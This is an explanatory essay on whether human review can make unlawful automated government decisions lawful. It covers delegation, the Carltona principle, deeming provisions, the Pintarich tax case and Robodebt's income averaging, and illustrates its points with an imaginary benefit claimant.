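# Can human review make an unlawful automated government decision lawful?

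## What makes an automated government decision unlawful, and where can a human step in?

The British Government Legal Department's *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022) defines administrative law as the branch of law that governs the relationship between the government and citizens. Much of it concerns decisions about individuals, such as who receives a visa, a pension or home care, and who owes the state money. Officials once made these decisions by reading a file, but computers now make some of them outright and prepare many others.

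An automated decision is a decision under a legal power in which a computer system, however simple, produces the outcome or a step that settles it. Most of the automated systems that Australia's federal government runs follow fixed rules, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024); a typical one calculates a rate of payment from a formula in an Act. Others use machine learning to derive their rules from past cases. The Department counted 46 federal Acts that authorise automation. In the United Kingdom, a legal charity's register of such systems listed 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making by 2025, according to the Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state*.

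People who lose money or a visa through such a system sometimes object that the decision was unlawful, and agencies often reply that a human checked it. Several different things can be wrong with a decision, and whether that is a good reply depends on which of them occurred.

### Powers, duties and discretions

Officials have only the powers that the law gives them. For most decisions about benefits, visas and debts, those powers come from statute. A statutory power is a named person's or office's authority to decide something under conditions set by legislation. In all the countries compared here, an official who lacks the power or ignores its conditions acts unlawfully, even if the result is sensible.

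The rule long predates computers. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) describes a British case from the 1970s in which the education secretary ordered the council of Tameside, in northern England, to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. A statute let him give such an order if a council was behaving unreasonably. He thought Tameside was, because it had little time left to select pupils for the grammar schools and the teachers were threatening not to help. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against him, so the decision was unlawful even though it was made entirely by people. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, thought the minister had not found out enough about whether the council could manage the selection without the teachers.

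Statutes usually use "must" when a decision-maker has a duty to reach one outcome, and "may" when the decision-maker has a discretion. A discretion is a power to choose between lawful outcomes after considering the individual case.

For example, an imaginary Act creates a heating allowance of $40 a week. The Director of Benefits must pay it to anyone over 65 whose weekly income after tax is below $600, and must claim it back from anyone who did not qualify. Those are duties, because once the facts are known, the Act allows only one answer. The Director may also write off a debt if repayment would cause hardship. That is a discretion, so two conscientious officials could look at the same bank statement and lawfully disagree. The Act permits delegation, a lawful transfer of the Director's powers to someone else, but only to senior officers. It requires written reasons and does not mention computers.

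Mrs Pell is 71, cleans offices part-time and has drawn the allowance for thirty weeks. She earns $640 a week before tax and $580 after. The agency writes to tell her that she never qualified, that she owes $1,200 and that it will not write off any of the debt.

A duty is often, but not always, easier to automate than a discretion. If the Act had promised the allowance to anyone in an "inadequately heated home", the Director would have to pay everyone who met the test, but somebody would still have to judge what "inadequately" means. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), a guidance note from the office that drafts Australia's federal bills, groups discretions with evaluative judgements of this kind. The Office considers a decision riskier to automate the more human thought it requires.

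### How an official must decide, and who may check

Procedural fairness is the duty to give an affected person notice, a chance to respond and an unbiased decision-maker. Lawyers also call it natural justice or, in the United States, procedural due process. How much it requires depends on the statute and on what the person stands to lose.

Reasons are the decision-maker's explanation of how the facts and the rule led to the result. A duty to give them often comes from a particular statute. In Australia, one source is section 13 of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, which the legal scholar Anna Huggins cites in *Addressing Disconnection*.

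A person who disagrees with a decision may have several ways to challenge it. One is internal review, in which another official of the same agency reconsiders the decision. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), the work plan of the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, notes that such reviews determine many more social security, immigration and tax claims than courts and tribunals do. Sometimes a person must go through internal review before appealing.

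In merits review, a reviewer, usually a tribunal, decides afresh what the "correct or preferable" decision is. In this Australian phrase, "correct" applies when the decision-maker has a duty with only one right answer, and "preferable" applies when they have discretion to choose among several lawful decisions.

Judicial review is narrower, because a court examines whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. Huq gives an English example from 2014, a dispute over the reburial of Richard III. The court explained that an authority does not break the law merely by failing to make further inquiries that would have been sensible or desirable. So Mrs Pell could ask a tribunal to look at her payslips and bank balance and reach its own view, while a court would ask whether the Director had kept within the Act and decided lawfully.

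### Five defects

An automated decision can go wrong in law in at least five ways, and Mrs Pell's letter has all of them.

1. Nobody with authority made the decision. The Act gives the power to the Director and the Director's delegates. Suppose that the program calculated the debt and sent the letter to the printer before any of them saw it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's position is that, in Australian federal law, a system that itself makes an administrative decision needs express legislative authority. The power to decide and the permission to automate are separate things, and an agency needs both. Government News, in *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines*, reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about Australian federal agencies, wants agencies to identify the legislation behind each. Some Acts contain a deeming provision, which treats a computer's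 output as the decision of a named official. The heating allowance Act has none.

2. The program applied the wrong legal rule. The Act counts income after tax and the program counts it before tax, so the program finds a debt where the Act creates none. Huggins explains how easily this happens. Each instruction in computer code has one fixed meaning, whereas the legal meaning of a statutory phrase can depend on its context and on presumptions that appear nowhere in the text. Programmers commonly lack the legal training to notice. The text also moves: between 2013 and 2017 the Australian parliament amended the Social Security Act about once a month on average. An official can misread an Act too, but a misreading in code goes into every letter. And since Australian courts, which have the last word on what a statute means, rule only on actual disputes, no judge will check the code in advance.

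3. Nobody exercised the discretion. The program refuses to write off any debt above $1,000, and Mrs Pell has just paid for her husband's funeral. Nothing in the program's data records the funeral, and nothing would change if it did. In both Australian and UK law this is fettering: unlawfully closing off a discretion by applying a fixed rule to every case. An agency may have a policy about large debts, so long as the official who applies it remains willing to make an exception.

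4. The procedure was unfair. The letter was the first Mrs Pell heard of any doubt about her income. The agency had a wage record from her employer and never showed it to her, so she had no chance to point out the tax. She may not even know that a computer was involved. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that people are often unaware of uses of AI that affect them and their rights.

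5. The agency did not give adequate reasons. The letter contains a sum and a date for payment. It leaves out the income figure, the weeks in question and the rule, which is why Mrs Pell cannot see that the rule was the wrong one.

The defects overlap, and poor reasons tend to make the others harder to detect. A court may also look for defects beyond these five. The Welsh Government's *Making good decisions* (2021), a guide to the grounds of judicial review, also includes irrelevant considerations, disappointed legitimate expectations, unreasonableness and lack of proportionality. Any of these could arise in an automated decision. In Australia, the Attorney-General's Department says that the requirements of administrative law apply whether a human or a system makes the decision, and that a decision that breaches them may be invalid.

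### A lawful decision and a correct one

If Mrs Pell instead took home $700 a week, well over the limit, she would have received $1,200 that the Act did not allow her, and the program's figure would be correct to the dollar. The outcome could still be unlawful, because no one with authority decided anything, no one asked for her side, and no one considered the funeral.

A harsh decision can also be lawful. A delegate of the Director writes to Mrs Pell before deciding, reads her reply, considers the funeral, and explains in a clear two-page letter that she can afford to repay ten dollars a week. Another delegate would have let the debt go. Refusing to do so is harsh, but a court in Australia or England would not set the decision aside for harshness alone.

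If a statute allows only one answer and the program applies a different rule, the result is both inaccurate and unlawful. But in Australia, a plain mistake of fact, such as a misread payslip, is more often a matter for merits review than for a court.

Much of the argument for automation is about accuracy, which does not answer an objection about authority or a fair hearing. The Attorney-General's Department may well be right that officials also make mistakes, because of complicated and frequently amended legislation, staff turnover and pressure of work, and that a well-designed system can be more accurate and consistent. *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era* (Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a list of the values of public law by Robert French, a former chief justice of Australia. The list includes lawfulness, rationality, fairness, accountability and an intelligible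 explanation, but does not list accuracy separately.

Public acceptance of an automated system does not make it lawful, and a parliament can authorise one that most voters dislike. In a policy paper on the subject, the Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney quotes constituents' opinions about how a government ought to behave. One wants a human to oversee any algorithm. Another is comfortable with automation where entitlement depends partly on inflexible criteria, but not where there is room for discretion. The second view is close to the lawyers' distinction between duty and discretion.

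### Where a person may appear

A person can take part at the start of the process by supplying inputs. For example, a clerk reads Mrs Pell's payslip and types $640 into a box. The clerk decides nothing about any debt, although a typing error could create one.

Later in the process, an official may sign off the output, which means approving it before it takes effect. Sign-off can involve very different amounts of work. In one arrangement that the Attorney-General's Department describes, the computer recommends a decision and the official agrees to it without any significant analysis of the data. In another, the official analyses the computer's work before signing. The file may look the same in both cases. In Mrs Pell's case, the official might be a senior officer who holds the Director's delegated power and has a screen of letters waiting, each with a name, a sum and a button marked "approve".

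Which step in such a sequence counts as the decision is not always obvious. Under Australia's 1977 Act, the courts look for a step that is final, or operative and determinative, and do not generally count intermediate conclusions. The program's finding about Mrs Pell's income may therefore not be a "decision", even though everything after it follows automatically. The Attorney-General's Department accepts that some automated steps influence the outcome so much that they may deserve the same safeguards as a fully automated decision.

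Finally, a person may review the decision afterwards. If Mrs Pell objects, an internal reviewer can take out the payslip, and a tribunal can do so later. Either may be able to make a substituted decision, a new one that replaces the old. In *Automated decision making* (2026), an updated version of its note, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel asks officials who commission legislation to consider whether a substituted decision will itself be open to merits review. Review tends to depend on somebody asking for it. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts, did considerable harm before complaints and appeals could stop it.

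### What "a human was involved" can answer

Each of the five defects is a failure to do a specific thing. Human involvement answers an objection based on one of these defects only if the human did that thing and was entitled to do it.

The clerk helps very little. By typing carefully, the clerk can confirm that Mrs Pell's gross pay is $640, but the program still compares that figure with the wrong limit, and the clerk has no power to decide whether Mrs Pell owes anything.

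The senior officer is a harder case because she holds the power to decide. Her approval may meet the objection that nobody with authority decided, provided that pressing the button amounts to deciding. But it does not correct the tax mistake, and comparing the letter with the program's own calculation won't reveal that mistake, because both contain it. Nor can she exercise the discretion unless she knows about the funeral and feels free to let the debt go. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that a reviewer needs real permission, and enough time, to act on an independent judgement. An officer with four hundred letters to clear by five o'clock has the legal power to refuse any of them but may be unable to do so in practice. However carefully the officer considers the letter, Mrs Pell has still had no chance to speak and will still receive a page without reasons.

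The internal reviewer can do much more. After checking the payslip and speaking to Mrs Pell by telephone, the reviewer can apply the after-tax rule, consider hardship, and explain the result. But by then some weeks have passed, and Mrs Pell may have paid. It is also legally unclear whether the reviewer has corrected the first decision or made a second one. If the first decision had no legal force, there may have been nothing to review.

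No general rule settles these points. The Law Commission considers it an open question in England and Wales whether an automated system may lawfully carry out a particular statutory function. New Zealand has no overarching law on the subject either, and its Law Commission announced in April that the justice minister had asked it for a review (*Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government*, 2026). In Europe, the legal scholar Anca-Monica Ardeleanu argues that the traditional view of officials as the final decision-makers is increasingly hard to sustain, but that an algorithm cannot replace them because it has no legal standing (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Ardeleanu on Algorithmic Administrative Authority*, 2026).

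The question is what power and information a person must have had, how much thought they must have given the decision, and at what stage, before an agency can rely on their involvement to call the decision lawful. In Mrs Pell's case, a clerk entered her wages, a senior officer approved the letter, and a reviewer will look at it again if she asks. These facts don't show that anyone has lawfully decided that she owes $1,200.

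## May a computer exercise a power that the law gives to an official?

Mrs Pell's letter went to the printer before the Director of Benefits or any delegate had seen it. To defend the decision, the agency has to argue either that the Director could delegate the power to a program or that the Director exercised it by using one. Judges made the rules on both points with people in mind, before offices had computers.

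### Who may act for the holder of a power

In Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada, the holder of a statutory power must exercise it personally unless the statute, expressly or by implication, lets someone else do so. Legislators choose an office for its holder's seniority, expertise or accountability to them, and the choice would mean little if the holder could give the work to anyone. In *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (2023), the legal scholar Paul Daly suggests that this rule is the reason Canada and Britain have statutes authorising computers to make decisions. Without those statutes, letting a computer decide might be an unlawful transfer of the power.

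An Act can relax the rule by allowing delegation, as the heating allowance Act does for senior officers. But many Acts give a power to "the Minister" or "the Secretary of State", who could not read every file. The English Court of Appeal addressed this problem in Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works (1943). Wartime regulations let the Commissioners, a government body headed by a minister, take over land and buildings. An assistant secretary, a fairly senior civil servant, wrote to a food company to requisition its factory, and the company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene answered that ministers have too many functions to attend to in person, so responsible officials normally exercise a minister's powers under the minister's authority. Constitutionally, the official's decision is the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

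A Carltona official therefore acts as the minister, unlike a delegate, who receives the power and exercises it as his or her own. The principle rests on an assumption about what Parliament intended, and a statute can displace it. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the Northern Irish politician, for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider his detention personally and a junior minister had considered it instead. Australian courts also apply a version of the principle.

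### Delegate, agent or tool

A program is poorly suited to be a delegate. The heating allowance Act rules it out because a program is not a senior officer. An Act that allowed delegation to "any person" would hardly help, since a program is not a person in law. A program also holds no office, and nobody can question it about its judgement or dismiss it for judging badly. Australian courts have considered a related question in deciding who counts as an "officer of the Commonwealth", the constitutional phrase that defines whose acts the High Court can review. They have looked for someone whom the Commonwealth appointed and can remove, and who accepted an office and a salary. Johnson and Harradine (2024), in *The adequacy of judicial review as a means of overseeing the use of automation*, find it difficult to see how a computer could meet that test. The test concerns the High Court's jurisdiction,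 not delegation, but it suggests how an Australian court might approach a claim that a program held delegated power.

The agency might do better to argue that the program acted for the Director as the assistant secretary acted for the minister in Carltona. Part of Lord Greene's reasoning fits computers fairly well. Just as no minister could attend to every requisition, no department could calculate millions of payments by hand, and a minister can answer to Parliament for a faulty program as for a careless clerk. But in Carltona an official had thought about the factory, and the principle settles whose decision it is once an official has made one. Extending it to a case that no official has looked at would be a considerable step, and an agency would be unwise to rely on a court taking it.

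The third possibility is that the program is only a tool. An official who multiplies thirty weeks by $40 on a calculator has not delegated anything to the calculator. But that official still decides, and Mrs Pell's agency cannot name anyone who decided her case. The agency could reply that the Director decided in advance by approving the program's rules, and that the program only carried out the decision. This is fairly persuasive for the weekly payment, because the Act allows only one answer on given facts. It fails for the write-off, because the law against fettering forbids deciding in advance that nobody with a debt above $1,000 will have it written off, whatever the circumstances.

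The courts have not fully settled this. Huggins lists the meaning of delegation in computerised decision-making among the questions that automation raises for Australian law. Legislatures have mostly acted without waiting for the courts to resolve it.

### Statutes that let a computer decide

Section 6A of Australia's *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* is a typical deeming provision. *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), a set of training slides from the law firm HWL Ebsworth, quotes it under the heading "Is there a source of power?" The section works in three steps.

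1. The Secretary, the head of the department, "may arrange for the use, under the Secretary's control, of computer programs". This is a power to set up a system, and the Secretary need not use it.
2. The arrangement may cover any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. A program therefore cannot do anything that the Secretary could not have done.
3. When a program under such an arrangement produces a decision, the Act treats it as the Secretary's.

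The third step is a deliberate legal fiction. When a program cancels a payment, the law treats the Secretary as having cancelled it, even if the Secretary has never heard of the person concerned. The section does not require anyone to look at the case.

Australia has many provisions of this kind. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, cites a journalist's list of 29 across 11 federal agencies in 2017. Their wording varies in ways that could matter. Section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953* lets the Minister arrange to use computer programs wherever the Minister "may or must take administrative action" under the relevant part of the Act. The word "must" extends the provision to duties as well as discretions, and "administrative action" is broad enough to include steps short of a decision.

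Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* allows computers to make decisions without relying on the fiction. An officer acting under the Secretary of State's authority may make a decision, and so may "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The provision for officers puts the Carltona principle into statute. Parliament mentioned computers separately, which suggests that the drafters did not think they could rely on the principle to cover them, although they may only have wanted to remove a doubt. The officer's responsibility is for the computer's operation, so the section does not require the officer to read its output. A contractor's computer may also make the decision if the contractor may lawfully make it.

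Section 2 applies only to a list of social security and child support laws. Parliament has added to the list over the years, and it now includes Part 1 of the Welfare Reform Act 2012, which created universal credit, the main benefit for people of working age. A British agency that wants to automate parking permits or planning consents must find authority elsewhere.

Under section 186.1 of Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001), the computer is a tool and the Minister or officer remains the decision-maker. The Minister may use an automated system "to make a decision or determination", and an officer may use one that the Minister has made available. Parliament added this in 2015 and introduced it with the phrase "for greater certainty", which Canadian drafters use for something they believe the law already allows. On that view, the section gave ministers no new power and only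 prevented a dispute about the power they had. The wording fits less well when the system does everything. Daly describes a Canadian process for temporary visas in which the computer automatically approves the eligibility of simple applications and sends complicated ones to officers. It is a stretch to say that an officer "used" the system to decide a question that no officer considered.

Germany's legislature was more restrictive. Section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). A margin of assessment is, roughly, room for the authority to judge for itself whether a legal condition is met. The section came into force on 1 January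 2017 as part of a law to modernise tax procedure, according to the legal scholars Ludwigs and Velling.

Section 35a alone thus does not authorise any particular system. One of the further provisions it requires is in the rules on Germany's broadcasting fee. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets the regional broadcasters issue fee notices fully automatically, but again excludes decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment. A fee that everyone in the same position owes is well suited to such automation. Mrs Pell's write-off would not qualify under a rule of this kind in Germany, however clearly another statute permitted automation. Because section 35a covers only fully automated acts, the exclusion in practice keeps a person in any process that involves discretion. The Australian, British and Canadian provisions contain no such exclusion.

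### What a deeming provision leaves undone

Suppose parliament adds a section like 6A to the heating allowance Act, and the agency runs Mrs Pell's case through the program again. The finding that she owes $1,200 is now the Director's decision, so she can no longer object that nobody with authority made it. The other four defects remain: the Director has now misread the Act, fettered the discretion, and given Mrs Pell no hearing and no reasons.

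A deeming provision treats a computer's decision as an official's, but the decision must still comply with the rest of the law. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a report by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes automatic cancellations of job seekers' payments under the Act that contains section 6A, even though the law required consideration of their circumstances.

This is why Daly calls the usefulness of such provisions "somewhat questionable". A decision-maker with statutory permission to automate must still comply with the other principles of administrative law. He adds that the provisions contribute nothing to what he calls administrative justice, the moral standards that good administration should meet. He is right that they cover little, but without authority to decide, even a correctly calculated debt is unlawful. The provisions may also help people who want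 to challenge a decision. Johnson and Harradine point out that deeming may overcome the objections that a court has no "decision" to review and no official who made it. Section 6A names the Secretary, so a person who wants to sue has a defendant.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel builds that idea into its March 2026 drafting guidance. The guidance requires express authority for any system that itself makes administrative decisions under federal legislation. It also requires the bill to nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for those decisions. The bill usually does this by deeming the decisions to be that person's. The Office suggests nominating the minister, the departmental secretary or an agency's chief executive. It also suggests "the entity itself" where an agency has separate legal personality, although such an entity is not a natural person.

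The bill must also define which administrative actions the system may take, and the Office expects it to contain transparency requirements and safeguards. Agencies must consult the Attorney-General's Department before they instruct the drafters. They should seek the Department's advice if the system will exercise discretion or make judgements such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made "reasonable efforts". The guidance warns that Senate committees will look for these features in a bill and will ask whether the system could fetter a discretion. Australia has no general ban like Germany's and relies on officials and senators to notice problems before a bill becomes law.

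The guidance is not law, and a court could disagree with it. It carries a notice that it is neither official policy nor a substitute for legal advice. It also leaves agencies an obvious way to avoid the requirement for express authority. The Office counts a system that only recommends a decision as automated decision-making, but it requires express authority only where the system makes the decision. An agency without a deeming provision therefore has good reason to describe its program as making recommendations and to find an official who will approve them.

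### The letter to Mr Pintarich

Deeming provisions rest on the assumption that a computer's output can be a decision. In a 2018 Australian case, nobody applied such a provision to a computer-generated letter, and the court held, by two judges to one, that the letter did not record a decision.

Joseph Pintarich was late with his tax returns for four years. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement of account for $1,156,787.72, of which about $821,000 was tax and about $335,000 was an interest charge called the general interest charge. By statute the Commissioner of Taxation "may remit", or waive, all or part of this charge in certain circumstances, including where special circumstances make it fair and reasonable. The Commissioner had delegated this power to the Deputy Commissioner, and Mr Celantano, an officer in Hobart, had authority to exercise it in the Deputy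 Commissioner's name.

Mr Pintarich's accountant asked for all the interest to be waived, and early in December Mr Celantano telephoned Mr Pintarich. Mr Celantano noted that Mr Pintarich would pay the tax in full "whilst we consider" the interest, but Mr Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing, to take to the bank.

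Mr Celantano then keyed some details into a "template bulk issue letter", one of hundreds of templates the office used. The system generated a letter dated 8 December and sent it from another location, over the Deputy Commissioner's signature block. Mr Celantano did not read it first. The letter thanked Mr Pintarich for promising to pay his "outstanding account" and agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. It described this sum as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The sum was nearly $318,000 less than the November total.

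ANZ Bank relied on the letter in lending Mr Pintarich the money, and he paid on the due date. When his accountant wrote to check that the matter was closed, Mr Celantano replied that he was still considering the interest. In May 2015 the tax office refused to waive most of it and demanded $344,604.90 within fourteen days. In August it told him that it had issued the December letter in error. After a further application, the Deputy Commissioner waived part of the interest in May 2016.

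Mr Pintarich asked the Federal Court to set that last decision aside. He argued that the December letter had already waived the interest, apart from the small amount in the lump sum, and that the Deputy Commissioner could not exercise the same power twice. He lost, and appealed. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Full Court of the Federal Court agreed with him that the letter's natural meaning was that $839,115.43 would clear the whole debt, including interest, but two of them dismissed his appeal.

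Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive the interest needed both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expressed the conclusion. The letter was such an act, but there was no conclusion behind it. Mr Celantano had decided to give Mr Pintarich time to pay the tax. He had not decided anything about the interest, partly because he believed he could not. An internal policy allowed officers of his rank to waive at most $75,000, although his legal authority had no limit. Nobody else had considered the request either.

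The majority in *Pintarich* took their two-part test from *Semunigus*, a 1999 refugee case. A tribunal member had signed a decision and handed it to the registry, and more submissions for the applicant arrived later that day. Nobody doubted that the member had reached a conclusion. The court had to decide whether signing the decision and handing it over had made it final. The majority in *Pintarich* recognised that this was a different issue, but thought that the judge in *Semunigus* had accurately described what making a decision generally involves. They did not present the description as a universal definition. For instance, they accepted an earlier ruling about two organisations that wanted to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. Under that ruling, the local council had decided to refuse one organisation a permit by granting one to the other, even if nobody had considered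 the refusal.

### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr would have allowed the appeal. He thought a court should ask whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the act as a decision. Mr Celantano had the file and the authority, and he meant to send a letter. Its contents were not what he intended, but an official who signed a dictated letter without checking it for the typist's mistakes would not be allowed to disown it. A court order is still an order even if the judge meant something else, though there are procedures for correcting it.

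Justice Kerr accepted that people can safely ignore some documents, such as a tax demand from a dog catcher, because they are too far from any real power. Mr Pintarich, however, had received a letter from the right office about the matter he had raised, and nothing had alerted him to a mistake. Justice Kerr also thought it artificial for the tax office to stand by the payment date in the letter but not what it said about interest.

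His comments on automation went further than the facts required. He observed that departments were already making decisions in bulk without human thought, and said the law's idea of a decision "cannot be static". He mentioned a provision in the Business Names Registration Act 2011 that treats a computer program's decision as the agency's.

His strongest point may be technical. The tax office could have argued that it did make a decision in December but that the decision was invalid for jurisdictional error, which in Australian law is an error so serious that the decision lacks legal force. An agency can sometimes treat such a decision as a nullity and decide again. That argument would have required the office to identify a legal error in its own conduct. Instead, the office argued that it had never made a decision, even an invalid one. The majority's approach lets an agency escape a mistake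 by proving what its own officer was thinking, which the recipient of a letter cannot know.

The majority also had a legitimate concern. The Commissioner may waive interest only if satisfied of certain things, and it would be odd for the state to give up some $318,000 because of a badly chosen template. But public money could have been protected without the two-part test, because the tax office could have challenged the validity of the waiver, which it declined to do.

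### Who bears the loss

The majority acknowledged that the result might look unfair and might create uncertainty for people who rely on letters from government, but they thought the circumstances were "quite unusual" and unlikely to recur often. They noted that an agency would usually need evidence to show that its letter did not reflect a real conclusion. In this case, the evidence was largely Mr Celantano's own account and his notes.

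Mr Pintarich might also have held the tax office to its letter by arguing that the letter and his payment made a contract, or that the office was estopped, meaning that it could not go back on a statement he had relied on to his detriment. The appeal judges raised both arguments themselves at the hearing, but unanimously refused to let him pursue them because he had not made them at the trial, where the tax office might have called different evidence. The court therefore did not decide whether either argument can succeed against an agency that sends a mistaken automated letter. Mr Pintarich still owed most of the interest, on top of the new loan, and the court ordered him to pay the costs of the appeal.

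His reliance on the letter was open to criticism, because the tax office sent him four more statements of account between December and February, each showing a larger balance than the last. The Deputy Commissioner later gave these as a reason for not waiving everything. As far as the judgment shows, the bank, ANZ, had only the letter. Justice Kerr noted that ANZ may have lent money it would otherwise have kept, and that the majority's decision might put the tax office's interests ahead of a third party's.

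In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it thought the case was too unlikely to succeed. Huggins reports that senators then asked the tax office whether people could trust its letters. Neil Olesen, the Second Commissioner, agreed that the episode looked bad and promised improvements.

The office responded formally in a draft statement, which the law firm Sladen Legal quotes at length in *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*. The office had replaced the unclear wording in the template, which it had used 82,217 times in the year to October 2018. Most of those letters presumably reflected what the officer intended, so the figure is consistent with the majority's view that such mistakes are rare, but even a small error rate would put many taxpayers in Mr Pintarich's position. The office also maintained that whether a document records a decision depends on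 the surrounding facts as well as its terms. Sladen Legal objected that this left taxpayers to work out for themselves what the Commissioner had decided.

### How far the mental-process test reaches

If every decision required a human mental process, a fully automated output in Australia would be a decision only if legislation made it one. Strangely, Mrs Pell could then truthfully say that nobody had ever refused to write off her debt, yet the debt would remain. She might also be unable to go to court, because review under Australia's 1977 Act requires a decision. Huggins cites a warning by Ng and colleagues that agencies could have a "perverse incentive" to automate completely and so avoid judicial review.

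The majority asked only whether anyone had exercised the particular power to waive interest. They found the cases on the 1977 Act of limited help, if any, although Johnson and Harradine summarise the judgment as holding that the letter was not a decision for the purposes of that Act. The tax office itself argued that the case laid down no wider principle for "intelligent" decision-making systems, since the responsibility lay with an individual officer. Huggins replies that the majority applied a general statement about decisions to a computer's mistake, which gives the judgment a wider influence whatever they intended. She cites a later Federal Court judgment, Grass v Slattery (2018), as an example. She has a point about influence, but the narrow reading fits the majority's reasons better. The program in this case had not decided anything either, because it only filled in a template after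 a man who was not considering a waiver typed in some figures.

Legislation can displace the test. Daly accepts that statutory authority for automation would undercut the argument that a machine's decision is not a decision, which is perhaps the best answer to his own doubt about such provisions. It is unclear how far a deeming provision replaces the thinking that a decision would otherwise require. On a generous reading of section 6A, a program's output counts as the Secretary's decision in every respect, including any conclusion that the Secretary had to reach. On a stricter reading, the section settles only who made the decision, and if another section requires the Secretary to consider a person's circumstances, somebody still has to consider them. The stricter reading seems better, because the generous one would let a general section about computers cancel every specific duty to think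 about a case, and a parliament that wanted that result would probably say so.

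## Why did human checking not save Robodebt?

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that demanded repayment of welfare benefits, often from people who did not owe the money. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, and the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists four successive versions of it. Despite the name, the first version was manual, and in the test case the government conceded, an official had reviewed the file and approved the debt.

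### How averaging produced a debt

Centrelink, the government's benefits service, asked recipients to report their earnings every fortnight and adjusted each payment accordingly. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker, and could give a single figure for the whole financial year. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, describes how the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared the two records. The Department divided a person's annual income evenly across the fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported for each one, and invited the person to explain any difference. If the person failed to explain it, the Department demanded repayment.

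In an illustrative case, a person earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. In the fortnights without work, Centrelink pays a benefit of $600, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $200. The person reports everything honestly and every payment is correct. But the year's earnings of $26,000, spread evenly, come to $1,000 a fortnight.

| | Actual income | Benefit paid | Averaged income | Benefit due on averaged income | Apparent overpayment |
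|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 13 fortnights without work | $0 | $600 | $1,000 | $200 | $400 |
| Each of 13 fortnights with work | $2,000 | $0 | $1,000 | not calculated | $0 |

Thirteen apparent overpayments of $400 add up to an entirely false debt of $5,200. The calculation is also one-sided, because it covers only the fortnights in which Centrelink paid something. Someone who really earned $1,000 every fortnight could also have drawn $200 in each of the 13 working fortnights, a total of $2,600.

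An official can check this debt by dividing $26,000 by 26, subtracting $200, halving the remainder and multiplying by 13. The official can do this arithmetic correctly and still confirm a debt that does not exist.

Averaging works fairly well for someone on a fixed salary. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the practice for the later royal commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that it suits benefit recipients badly. Many do not work standard full-time hours, and for students the academic year does not match the tax year.

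### What officials did at each stage

Centrelink had compared its records with tax records long before Robodebt. The blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the account of the earlier routine from the inquiry's report. Each year officials picked out about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained, required the employer to supply more specific pay information. Officers averaged income only in limited circumstances, often because the recipient agreed that the result matched their real earnings.

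In the manual version of 2015, officers still handled cases, but the Department dropped most of the inquiries they used to make. If a recipient did not respond, officers raised a debt from the tax data. The Department later put the same rule into software.

The online version, fully released in September 2016, removed most of the officers as well. The Department sent 20,000 notices a week, and the staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would respond online. By late January 2017, the Department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online programme.

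The next version of Robodebt, introduced in February 2017, brought officials back into the process. A compliance officer considered the case if Australia Post reported that the first letter had arrived and the person did not respond within 28 days of the letter's date. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which both sides accepted in the test case, records what this involved for a woman named Deanna Amato.

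Ms Amato worked at a café and began full-time study in February 2012. She received $2,882.20 in Austudy, a benefit for students aged 25 or older, for April to June that year. In September 2017 the Department wrote to an address she had left three years earlier. Australia Post reported the letter delivered, but a second letter came back.

At 8.21 am on 27 February 2018, an officer spread a welfare recipient's annual earnings of $24,811 evenly across the year, which produced a provisional debt. Three minutes later, an officer phoned her and left a message. An officer left another message the next morning, and 53 minutes after that, an officer decided to apply the averaged figures.

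The Department's instructions told officers to look through the person's payment history, employers' names, past debts, compensation payments, documents and notes. But they also barred officers from using the fortnightly earnings the person had originally reported, unless a telephone conversation verified those earnings. So the file contained the most relevant evidence of what Ms Amato had earned while studying, but the officer had to leave it out of the calculation.

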